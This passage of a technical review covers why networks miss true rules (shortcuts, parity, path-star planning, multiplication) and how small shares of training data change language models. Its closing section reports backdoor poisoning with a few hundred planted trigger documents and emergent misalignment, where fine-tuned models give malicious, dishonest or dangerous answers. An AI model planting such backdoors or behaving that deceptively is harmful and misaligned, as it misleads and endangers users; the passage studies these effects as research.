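Differences in training time explain much of the disagreement. The theorem covers an early period of training, and in a similar period on both Waterbirds and the sum task, the network gets most of the minority examples wrong. The transformers trained for 60,000 steps, long enough for slow growth in the signal to matter. The minority share determines how long that growth takes, as the crossing times for the XOR network showed.

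More capacity can help or hurt. The one-layer transformers may have been too small to learn both the true rule and the shortcut, but the XOR network had far more neurons than it needed and failed anyway. Extra capacity can also let a network memorise the minority examples, as the large models on CelebA did, but only when training reuses the same examples. The XOR network trains on fresh examples, so the minority examples keep contributing to the gradient until the network learns the signal.

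When training examples repeat, the number of counterexamples matters as well as their share of the data. The sum task at λ = 0.1 has about 1,600 minority sequences, while Waterbirds has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. A large network can easily memorise those 56 images.

### The cost of a feature in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate how much data it takes to displace a shortcut. They treat learning as compression. Suppose someone already has the inputs and we want to send them the labels in as few bits as possible. We can send a description of a classifier p, followed by whatever corrections its predictions need. The total length is

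L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the classifier, and the sum is the number needed to encode the labels. A label takes 0.15 bits if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 bits if the probability is 0.1. The theory predicts that a network will use whichever feature gives the shortest total. As the dataset grows, the labels take more bits but the description of the classifier stays the same length, so a complex feature gives a shorter total only once there is enough data.

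For example, suppose shape predicts every label, and a background classifier takes 50 bits to describe while a shape classifier takes 1,000 (both numbers are made up). The shape classifier then has to save 950 bits on the labels to make up for its longer description.

| Minority share λ | Bits per label using the background | Examples needed before shape wins | Minority examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
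| 0.1 | 0.469 | 2,030 | 203 |
| 0.05 | 0.286 | 3,320 | 166 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 11,760 | 118 |

When counterexamples are rare, the dataset has to be much larger, but it needs fewer counterexamples in total. A classifier that relies on the background assigns a lower probability to the correct label of each one, so correcting it takes more bits.

More data can also lead the network away from the signal. Suppose now that 2% of the recorded labels don't match the animal's shape, while the background still agrees with 90% of them. A third classifier takes 10,000 bits to describe but predicts every recorded label, because it has learned which camera took each photograph and how that camera's operator labelled animals. It would fail on photographs from a new camera. The totals, in bits, are:

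| Training examples | Background | Shape | Camera details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 519 | 1,141 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,740 | 2,414 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 46,950 | 15,144 | 10,000 |

The shape classifier gives the shortest total between about 2,900 and 64,000 examples. Below that range, more data helps because it makes the shortcut's total longer than the shape classifier's. But more data hurts above the range, where including the camera details saves more bits than describing them takes. Marty and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting the amount of data can act as regularisation.

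They tested both predictions on images of coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether the digit was below 5. In the first test, the colour matched the label 75% of the time and the digit always did. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on the digit when it was larger. In the second test, 15% of the labels were wrong and colour alone did not help predict the label. A pattern in the last column of pixels showed which of two colour schemes applied, so pattern and colour together gave every label, including the wrong ones, but a network had to learn 100 patterns to use them. Networks relied on the digit most at intermediate dataset sizes, then shifted to the patterns as the datasets grew.

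Across many versions of these tasks, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The observed switch was gradual, but the theory predicts a sudden one because it compares classifiers that each use a separate set of features.

To measure L(p), Marty and colleagues trained networks on growing datasets in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples before the network had learned the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network needs few examples to learn it. The theory therefore predicts which feature a network will use when several compete, given how quickly it learns each one alone. It doesn't explain why one feature is harder for a network to learn than another. The measurements also require so much training that the tests covered only small networks and simple images.

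The measure does suggest why pretraining helps on Waterbirds. A network that already has features for birds needs fewer examples to learn the signal, so the signal requires fewer bits and can replace the background at a smaller dataset size.

The sum task is harder to reconcile with this account. At λ = 0.1, describing the 16,384 labels with the shortcut and corrections for its errors takes about 7,700 bits. Most of the larger two-layer transformers learned the true rule there, so the rule should take fewer bits than that. At λ = 0.5, the shortcut saves nothing and the labels take 16,384 bits without the rule, so the rule should save even more. But none of those transformers learned it, so gradient descent didn't find the shortest description there, although it was available in both cases.

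## Parity and path finding when the useful training signal is missing

Some of the transformers trained on sums failed even when the shortcut was useless, so a network can miss a rule without being misled by a feature. The standard example is parity, which Qiu and colleagues used in their experiments. When the inputs are bits, the label depends on whether a hidden subset of them has an even or an odd sum. The minority share λ is undefined here because there is no spurious feature, yet gradient descent still fails once enough bits are involved.

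In this section, a good solution is a network that gives the right answer on new inputs, whether that answer is a parity, a path through a graph or the product of two numbers.

### Nearly identical gradients

A small network can represent parity. Let s be the number of ones among the hidden bits and σ the ReLU. With three hidden bits, the function

f = 1 − 2σ(s) + 4σ(s − 1) − 4σ(s − 2)

is 1 when s is 0 or 2 and −1 when s is 1 or 3. Each further hidden bit needs one more unit.

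In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to compute the parity of random subsets of the d input bits. The networks had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, far more than parity requires. Accuracy after the same number of training steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing.

To explain this, they compared the gradients that different subsets would produce. Suppose any of N parities might have labelled the data. If the gradient is almost the same for all of them, a training step hardly depends on which one it was. For a parity h and the squared loss ½(f(x) − h(x))², the gradient is

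E[f(x)·g(x)] − E[h(x)·g(x)]

where E is the average over all inputs and g(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. Only the second term depends on h, and it measures how strongly h correlates with g. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated with each other. The squared correlations of g with all N parities therefore can't add up to more than the average squared length of g, which is at most some number G². Divided among N parities, that gives

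variance of the gradient across parities ≤ G²/N

If the subset can be any subset of d bits, N is 2^d. The bound holds for any weights and any architecture, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't avoid it. The table applies the bound to a few cases. Each label carries one bit of information, so identifying one of N subsets takes at least log₂ N examples.

| Total bits | Bits that count | Possible subsets | Fewest examples that could identify the subset | Typical gradient difference, at most |
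|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 435 | 9 | G/21 |
| 30 | 4 | 27,405 | 15 | G/166 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 | G/4,200,000 |
| 30 | Any number | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 30 | G/33,000 |
| 100 | Any number | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 | G/10¹⁵ |

A few dozen examples could be enough to identify the subset of bits, but gradient descent struggles to find it because a nearly correct guess predicts no better than chance. For example, a rule that uses nine of the ten correct bits and one wrong bit is right on only half of all inputs.

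### What it costs when few bits count

When only k of n bits matter, the search is smaller. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) describes the known lower bound for algorithms that see the data only through averages with a constant level of error. Such an algorithm needs at least on the order of n^k averages, although about k·log n examples contain enough information. Exclusive-or is the case k = 2, which is why networks could learn it fairly quickly when there was no shortcut.

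Barak and colleagues found that ordinary training comes close to this limit. They tried 15 combinations of network and settings, including ReLU networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units, on inputs of up to 30 bits, with up to four bits determining the parity. With at least one learning rate, every combination learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k.

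The error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Random guessing is an unlikely explanation because it would sometimes succeed at once, and Barak and colleagues saw no such early success in a million runs. The time to learn also depended much more on the starting weights than on the order of the examples. Their analysis shows that the gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the beginning, and training amplifies this advantage long before it affects the error, so a flat error curve doesn't prove that training has stalled. For an idealised network that multiplies k linear functions together, they prove that gradient flow spends almost all of its time with an error of at least 49%.

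### Which limits rest on assumptions

The variance bound and the n^k bound for algorithms that receive noisy averages are both theorems that rely on no unproven assumptions about computational complexity. Proving from the variance bound that training takes exponentially long also requires assuming that each gradient contains a small error, because an algorithm with perfect precision could in principle exploit even a tiny difference. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this error can be far smaller than a computer's rounding error.

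These theorems don't imply that parity is hard for every algorithm. If the bits are 0 or 1, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, whose unknowns vᵢ are 1 if bit i counts toward the sum and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if the input is (1, 0, 1) and the sum of the bits that count is odd, then v₁ + v₃ = 1. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, solves the system quickly.

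That method fails if some labels are wrong. Barak and colleagues write that noisy parity "is believed" to take any algorithm a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. Alekhnovich stated this conjecture in 2003, and several cryptographic schemes rely on it. A faster algorithm would refute the conjecture but would not affect the two theorems about gradients and averages.

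Training on small batches is another exception. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, point out that earlier work extended the lower bounds to SGD only under limits on the batch size and the precision of the gradients. The gradient on a single example can reveal all of that example's bits, which are obscured when gradients are averaged over many examples. Abbe and Sandon used this in 2020 to show that SGD on a specially constructed network can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The network in effect stores the examples and runs that algorithm on them, which ordinary networks with random starting weights are not built to do.

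### Hard to learn without bad local minima

Furman and colleagues prove that parity need not trap training in poor local minima, a possibility the lower bounds leave open because they don't describe the shape of the loss. They study tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs step by step along the branches of a tree. Each node multiplies the numbers that reach it and takes a weighted sum of the products, with trainable weights. A tree with n − 1 nodes can compute the parity of n bits.

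Furman and colleagues' theorem concerns the squared loss averaged over all inputs, with a target that the network can represent. It considers weight settings that have the smallest norm among all settings that compute the same function. Every local minimum of this kind has zero loss. Gradient flow that starts from a smallest-norm setting keeps this property throughout training. From any other setting with positive loss, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever increasing along the way. They verified the main theorem with the Lean proof assistant.

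The difficulty may instead come from very flat saddle points. When every weight in the parity network is ½, the gradient is zero, and moving a distance r from this point can lower the loss by at most C·r^(n/2 + 1) for some constant C. At an ordinary saddle, the loss can fall in proportion to r², so a move of 0.1 can lower it by about 0.01 times a constant. In the parity network with n = 32, the same move lowers it by at most 10⁻¹⁷ times a constant.

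At this point, the network gives odd and even equal scores on every input, so it has learned nothing about the bits, although Furman and colleagues describe it as having "halfway" learned parity. They don't prove that training passes near the saddle or that the saddle makes learning exponentially hard. The lower bounds are for parity over an unknown subset of the bits, while this example uses all n bits. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary neural networks, but it shows that removing bad local minima isn't enough to make every representable target easy to learn.

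### Supervising the intermediate steps

Another way to make parity learnable is to supply more labels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images at a time, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The label was the product of the k directions, with up as +1 and down as −1. One part of the network had to detect each line's direction, and a second part had to combine the results.

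Trained only on the final label, the network learned the task for k = 1 and k = 2 but made no progress for k = 3, even after 20,000 steps. With an added loss for the direction of each line, the same network learned the k = 3 task in 2,500 steps, so it was able to represent the solution.

The final label provides little guidance because it depends on the product of several line readings. Suppose the network initially reads each line correctly 55% of the time. The product of two readings is then right 50.5% of the time, and the product of three 50.05%. A slight improvement in reading lines therefore barely changes the accuracy of the final answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of the task, that the information in the gradient shrinks exponentially with k. In their measurements at the start of training, noise swamped the gradient's signal from k = 3 onwards. An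 earlier paper had attributed a similar failure to local minima.

### A path with one hard step

Text often already contains intermediate steps, but a shortcut can make them useless for learning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task to show this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. In a graph with several arms radiating from a central node, the model has to output the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. The input lists the graph's connections in random order, followed by the centre and the goal.

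Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with these connections, each pointing away from the centre:

4→5, 2→7, 10→6, 4→9, 8→2, 1→3, 5→10, 4→8, 9→1

The centre is 4 and the goal is 7, so the correct path is 4, 8, 2, 7. Language models learn to predict the next token, which here is a node. During training, they receive the correct earlier tokens as input even if their own predictions were wrong, a practice called teacher forcing.

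| Correct path so far | Next node | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Trace the path back from the goal, 7 to 2 to 8, or follow all three arms |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Find the connection that starts at 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Find the connection that starts at 2 |

Only the first step away from the centre requires planning. Each later step takes a single lookup, because training supplies the previous node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. The lookup doesn't help with the first step, but it is never wrong on the later ones, so the later nodes contain no counterexamples and, in the terms of the earlier sections, λ is zero.

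Bachmann and Nagarajan used a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the share of complete paths that were correct. The path length includes the centre.

| Model | Arms | Path length | Standard training | Prefix hidden | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
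| Small transformer | 2 | 5 | 49.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Small transformer | 5 | 5 | 19.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Large | 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 Large | 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-2 Large | 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Mamba | 5 | 5 | 20.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% |

Under standard training, the models picked an arm at random and then followed it correctly, so their accuracy was close to one divided by the number of arms. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. The models still reached perfect accuracy on the training graphs. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduces the failure and attributes the perfect training accuracy to memorising the first node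 of each training path.

### Why reversal and a hidden prefix help

In the reversed task, the model starts at the goal. The only connection into 7 comes from 2, and the only connection into 2 comes from 8. Each step is a single lookup, so the same lookup that caused failure on the forward task solves the reversed one. The model can write the path from right to left without working out the whole path before producing its first node.

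Hiding the prefix is a more informative test because the path keeps its original order. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct earlier nodes with identical placeholders, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. The node just before the goal is then the easiest to predict because one lookup finds it. Once the network can compute that node internally, the one before it is also a single lookup away. In GPT-2 Large, accuracy rose first on the later nodes, which is consistent with this account. But models trained from scratch mostly couldn't fit even the training data with this method, and no model managed paths of 20 nodes.

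The later nodes, then, are useful when they teach the network to trace the path backwards. With teacher forcing, the network instead learns to predict them by lookup, and they stop contributing to the gradient, which leaves only the first node to learn from. In a separate experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the rest of the path from the task, so that no shortcut was available, and GPT-2 Large still did no better than chance on the first node. The shortcut leaves the first node as hard to learn as it would be alone, because it removes the intermediate supervision that would have made it easier.

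They compare learning the first node alone to searching for the right combination of steps. If each of l steps could be any of c operations, and a single wrong one makes the answer useless, the learner has to search c^l combinations. Ten operations and four steps give 10,000 combinations, and 20 steps give 10²⁰. This resembles parity, where the learner gets no credit for a nearly correct subset.

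However, the argument rests on stronger assumptions than the bounds for parity. Tracing a path repeats the same operation at every step, so a network biased toward reusing one operation has only ten possibilities to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge this, and also that very short paths or earlier training on similar problems could make the first node learnable. They present their general argument as conceptual and empirical, and do not formally prove that teacher forcing fails.

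### Small changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund's 2024 paper confirmed the original result, with no successes in 11 runs for any number of arms from two to five. It then varied the order of the input. When each arm's connections stayed together in order and the question came before the graph, every run succeeded. When the connections were shuffled individually, every run failed, wherever the question was placed. This suggests that part of the difficulty is reassembling the arms. But keeping each arm in order makes the task too easy, as Frydenlund later pointed out, because the right first node is then always the same number of positions before the goal.

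Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several changes that avoid this problem, most of which keep teacher forcing. All the networks were small transformers trained on a continuous supply of new graphs. The following changes each produced successful runs on small graphs:

- Hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes during training, instead of all of them.
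- Choosing the goal from anywhere along the arm.
- Mixing graphs with arms of different lengths.
- Training on certain branching trees and testing on the original star-shaped graphs.

Choosing the goal from anywhere along the arm shows most clearly what these changes have in common. In the example graph, if the goal is 8, the first node is the goal itself. Finding the first node takes one backward lookup if the goal is 2, and two if the goal is 7. The easier questions teach the steps that the harder ones require, as in the staircase rules. A model can learn this version of the task even though the lookup shortcut is still available.

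Frydenlund concludes that models fail the task because its standard form provides no easier subproblems, and that this failure is not a general argument against next-token prediction. The evidence supports both points for small graphs, but it doesn't overturn the original finding, because the successful runs used different training data. In a version closer to the original setup, with a fixed dataset and the question after the graph, choosing varied goals worked in only 3 of 20 runs. All the methods became less reliable as the number or length of the arms increased.

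This also doesn't explain why the first node is so hard to learn alone. Frydenlund describes a construction by Hu and colleagues that turns parity into a version of the first-node problem, which suggests the problem is at least as hard as parity. One proposed reason is that the answer depends entirely on one token, the goal. Frydenlund tested this by naming several nodes on the correct arm. If the proposed reason were right, this should have helped, but it worked less well than naming one randomly chosen node on that arm. The result is inconclusive because the extra nodes also add noise.

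### Predicting more than one token

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the data and changed what the model predicts. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, they trained transformers to predict several upcoming tokens at once, with a separate output for each. At test time, the models still produced one token at a time. On graphs with two arms and paths of five nodes, training to predict two tokens at once gave 100% accuracy with 500,000 training graphs, while standard training stayed at 50% at every dataset size.

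Predicting two tokens partly blocks the lookup, because the node needed to find the second token is missing from the input. A further experiment, designed to test whether this was the only benefit, used trees that branch at every step, so a single lookup never determines the next node. On these trees, standard training improved with more data, but predicting several tokens still did better in most settings. On a logic task that required finding values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with standard training to 87.5% with seven predicted tokens. The gain on an arithmetic puzzle was much smaller, from 60.3% to 64.9%.

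They also worked out why the gradients differ in a simplified transformer with two layers. Take a graph with the connections 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, followed by the goal 0 and the centre 3. The middle node of the path is 6. The model can represent a two-step solution:

1. At each position, the first layer copies the token just before it. At the last position it copies the goal, 0. Where 0 appears in the list of connections, it copies 6.
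2. The second layer finds the goal in that list and outputs the token copied there, 6.

At the start of training, the second layer gives every position equal weight, so it can't yet use what the first layer copies. The token just before the last position is always the goal and never the middle node. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient for predicting the middle node therefore reduces the first layer's attention to the previous token, even though the solution depends on that attention. In the two-token version, a second output predicts the goal directly from the first layer. The previous token is always the right answer for this output, so the gradient strengthens the copying. Once the first layer has learned to copy the previous token, the second layer can learn to find the middle node.

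This is a rare case where one can trace how the gradient leads away from a known good solution, but the proof uses a heavily simplified model in which some weights stay fixed and the two layers are trained one after the other. It also covers only three-node paths, which Bachmann and Nagarajan expected a model to learn easily with standard training, so part of the failure may be specific to the simplified model. However, Huang and colleagues observed the same attention pattern in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

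*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. The model solved close to 100% of the star-shaped graphs at every size tested. In a comparison on stories, this method predicted the next token as well as standard training did, while several multi-token prediction objectives made next-token predictions worse.

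### Multiplication and the middle digits

A similar failure occurs in multiplying two four-digit numbers, although the task has no obvious shortcut. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products, with the digits written from right to left. With standard training, the model got fewer than 1% of products entirely right, although about 81% of individual digits were correct. A 12-layer network did no better.

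The digits differ in how much of the input they depend on. To find one, the network has to add up the products of several pairs of digits and the carry from the previous place. The last digit of this running sum is the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the calculation is:

| Place, from the right | Products of digits | Carry | Running sum | Digit | Under standard training |
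|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Learned early |
| 2 | 1 + 15 | 0 | 16 | 6 | Learned early |
| 3 | 0 + 3 + 15 | 1 | 19 | 9 | Learned later |
| 4 | 5 + 0 + 3 + 40 | 1 | 49 | 9 | Never learned |
| 5 | 15 + 0 + 8 | 4 | 27 | 7 | Never learned |
| 6 | 15 + 0 | 2 | 17 | 7 | Never learned |
| 7 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | Never learned |
| 8 | None | 4 | 4 | 4 | Learned early |

The last column describes the general pattern over training, not this one multiplication. The seventh digit involves only one new product, but its carry depends on all the places before it. The correct earlier digits don't reveal that carry. For example, a 9 in the fourth place could come from a running sum of 9, 49 or 89.

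The same small network reached 100% accuracy when Bai and colleagues trained it with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, each training example included the partial products and running totals between the question and the answer. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of this working, until only the question and answer remained. The finished model had learned to do the calculation internally, without writing out any working. Its first layer gathered pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions, and its second layer retrieved the information needed to compute each answer digit.

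As a second remedy, Bai and colleagues added a loss that trained two second-layer attention heads to predict the running sum at each place. Accuracy rose to 99% without any written working. As with the sloping lines, labels for an intermediate quantity were enough for training to find a solution that the network could already represent.

They describe the failed network as stuck in a local optimum because the loss on the middle digits stopped falling while those digits still produced gradients. A flat saddle point, or gradients with little useful information, could produce the same result, and they didn't measure the curvature that would tell these apart. Model size may also matter more than their 12-layer test suggests. They cite an earlier study in which a model with two billion weights reached 95% accuracy on multiplication after ordinary fine-tuning.

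*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication inherently requires a network to connect distant digits. It attributes this apparent need to writing the numbers in a single line. If the products of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only nearby cells, and a model with 321 parameters can carry it out. This result is compatible with Bai and colleagues' experiments because it changes both the input and the network. A transformer that reads the digits in a line still has to learn which distant pairs belong together, just as a model that reads a graph's connections in shuffled order has to reassemble its arms.

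## Language models changed by a small share of their training text

In the path-finding task, teacher forcing made most of each training example useless for learning to plan. With large language models, a tiny part of a huge and mostly ordinary dataset could change what the model learns. Researchers have tested this with repeated text, text written by other models, planted documents and bad answers. Some of these additions make the model worse at almost everything, while others change its behaviour only when the prompt contains a particular cue.

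In this section, the good solution is a model that handles ordinary text and questions as well as one trained without the added material. Most of these experiments have no defined spurious feature, so the shares of data below are not the minority share λ.

### Text repeated many times

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained transformers on 100 billion tokens each, where a token is a word or part of a word. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared only once, and the other 10% came from a small set of text repeated many times. They kept the repeated share at 10%, so more repeats meant a smaller set. For example, the set could be 1% of the data repeated ten times or 0.1% repeated 100 times.

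The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. A model with 800 million weights did worst at about 100 repeats, when it predicted new text little better than a model with 340 million weights. The repeated set was only 0.1% of the data, but repetition made it a tenth of the text the model trained on.

Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorisation explains the peak. With few repeats, the set is too large to memorise. With very many, it is so small that memorising it takes up little of the network's capacity. In between, the network can memorise the set but uses much of its capacity to do so. The peak did coincide with the point where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero. It also moved with model size, as about 1,220 repeats did the most harm to models with 10 to 100 million weights, while 122 repeats did the most harm to models with around a billion.

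Repeated training text harmed the models' ability to copy much more than their ability to predict ordinary text. One test measured how well a model predicted a paragraph from *Harry Potter* copied 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the worst number of repeats, some models did only as well as models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the same repetition did no more harm than making the model 15% smaller. Induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, also became weaker.

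A newer study, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), finds that the harm from repetition grows faster than the number of repeats, especially for large models with little unique text. The harm doesn't peak and then subside, probably because the study repeats the whole dataset, so more repeats don't shrink the set that the network has to memorise. The model also continues to learn from the repeated tokens, so repeating data can still be worthwhile when no more unique text is available.

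### Text written by another model

Synthetic data are text, images or labels that a model generated. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked whether a small share of such data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They worked mainly with linear regression, where they could derive the answer exactly.

Suppose the real labels follow a linear rule with weights w, plus some noise, and the synthetic labels follow a slightly different rule with weights w + δ. The inputs look the same in both cases. If a share p of the examples is synthetic, the weights that minimise the squared error on unlimited data are the average of the two rules:

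(1 − p)·w + p·(w + δ) = w + p·δ

On real data, this model has an error of p²c², where c² is the average squared gap between the outputs of the two rules. With n examples and d features, the test error is approximately

σ²·d/n + p²c²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. (This leaves out a small term that vanishes as n grows.) More data shrink the first term but not the second. The table shows what this means if σ² and c² are both 1.

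| Synthetic share p | Error left with unlimited data | Examples per feature before the two terms are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

"Collapse" is a strong word for the lower rows. Dohmatob and colleagues are right that a share of 1% can eventually stop additional data from reducing the error, but by then the error may be too small to matter.

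The theorem assumes a linear model and inputs drawn from a bell curve, and a second version covers networks with a fixed random hidden layer. The most important assumption is that the synthetic labels are wrong in a consistent way, since random errors would average out. Giving the synthetic examples less weight removes the limit only if their weight shrinks towards zero.

Small networks trained on MNIST digits stopped improving when the data included synthetic labels. The evidence from language models is weaker. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on children's stories, improved more slowly when some of the stories were synthetic. Dohmatob and colleagues predicted that its performance would eventually level off.

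In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object to the wider alarm about model collapse. They found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In the most alarming one, errors grow without limit as each generation of models trains on the output of the last. That happens when each generation discards all earlier data. If synthetic data instead accumulate alongside real data, the error probably stays bounded, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an error can stop falling without growing forever. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that synthetic data may change how quickly models improve with more data.

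*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reports both effects in a model that generates images. Each round of training added new real and generated images to the pool. The model improved over the rounds even when 75% of the added images were generated, and got worse only at 100%. But a larger generated share always gave a worse model. With 25% generated, the final error score was 13.5, compared with 10.3 for a model trained on the same number of real images and no generated ones. Each setting had only one run.

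In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test on language models, training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrasing keeps most of a page's content, so the gap between the theorem's two rules may be small.

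A model trained only on synthetic textbooks had a notably higher loss, and Kang and colleagues see this as a pattern that the theory of model collapse predicts. But the results match the theory only loosely. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, whereas the theorem predicts that the harm becomes more visible as the data grow. The theorem also assumes that the real training data match the test data. Kang and colleagues trained on unfiltered web text and tested on other collections, so synthetic text could supply something that the web text lacked. Their results therefore limit where the theorem applies without refuting it.

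### A fixed number of planted documents

Poisoning a model means planting harmful documents in its training data. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

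The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a hidden behaviour known as a backdoor. The larger models trained on more ordinary text, so the same documents made up a smaller share of their data.

| | 600 million weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens in 250 planted documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
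| Result with 100 documents | No working backdoor | No working backdoor |
| Result with 250 documents | Backdoor works | Backdoor works |

The backdoor also became effective at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes. In experiments with a different backdoor and with fine-tuning (additional training of a finished model), the number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the training text.

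In the further experiments, the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, even when the prompt contained a similar phrase. Training on clean text afterwards weakened the backdoor, but slowly and at different rates in different runs. None of the models had more than 13 billion weights, so the experiments don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for today's largest models.

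### When the count matters and when the share does

Ordinary data correct the effect of a synthetic label but not that of a planted document. As a made-up example, suppose a single weight controls the response to the trigger, and each planted document closes 1% of the remaining gap between that weight and its final value. The weight covers 63% of the distance after 100 documents, 92% after 250, and 99% after 500. Ordinary text never contains the trigger, so no amount of it moves this weight.

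In the regression model, real and synthetic examples have the same kinds of input, so they pull on the same weights. The weights settle where the two pulls balance. This balance depends on the share of each kind of example, so doubling both doesn't change it.

Real networks lie between these two cases. Training on clean text changes weights that the backdoor also uses, which may be why the backdoor fades. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could partly offset the dilution by clean text.

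The 250 planted documents varied but shared one pattern, so the easiest way to predict them was to learn that pattern. When the same passage instead appears 100 times, a network can lower its loss by memorising the passage, which doesn't help it predict other text.

### Bad answers in fine-tuning data

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Several groups have since varied the share of bad answers in the training data to see how large it must be to cause this effect.

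Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and mixed correct answers with incorrect ones. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, did the same in four domains. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) added bad medical answers to ordinary instruction data and measured honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives a threshold from similar experiments. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with helpful chat answers.

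| Study | Bad data | Share of bad data and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Misalignment appears at 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Mild misalignment appears at 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong answers on finance, health and law | Noticeable only above 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong code | No effect on conduct in any mixture |
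| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Misaligned samples in clean instruction data | Substantial dishonesty at 1–5% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code, ordinary questions | Under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers misaligned, even at 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code, questions with a coding cue | Misalignment still visible at 5% |

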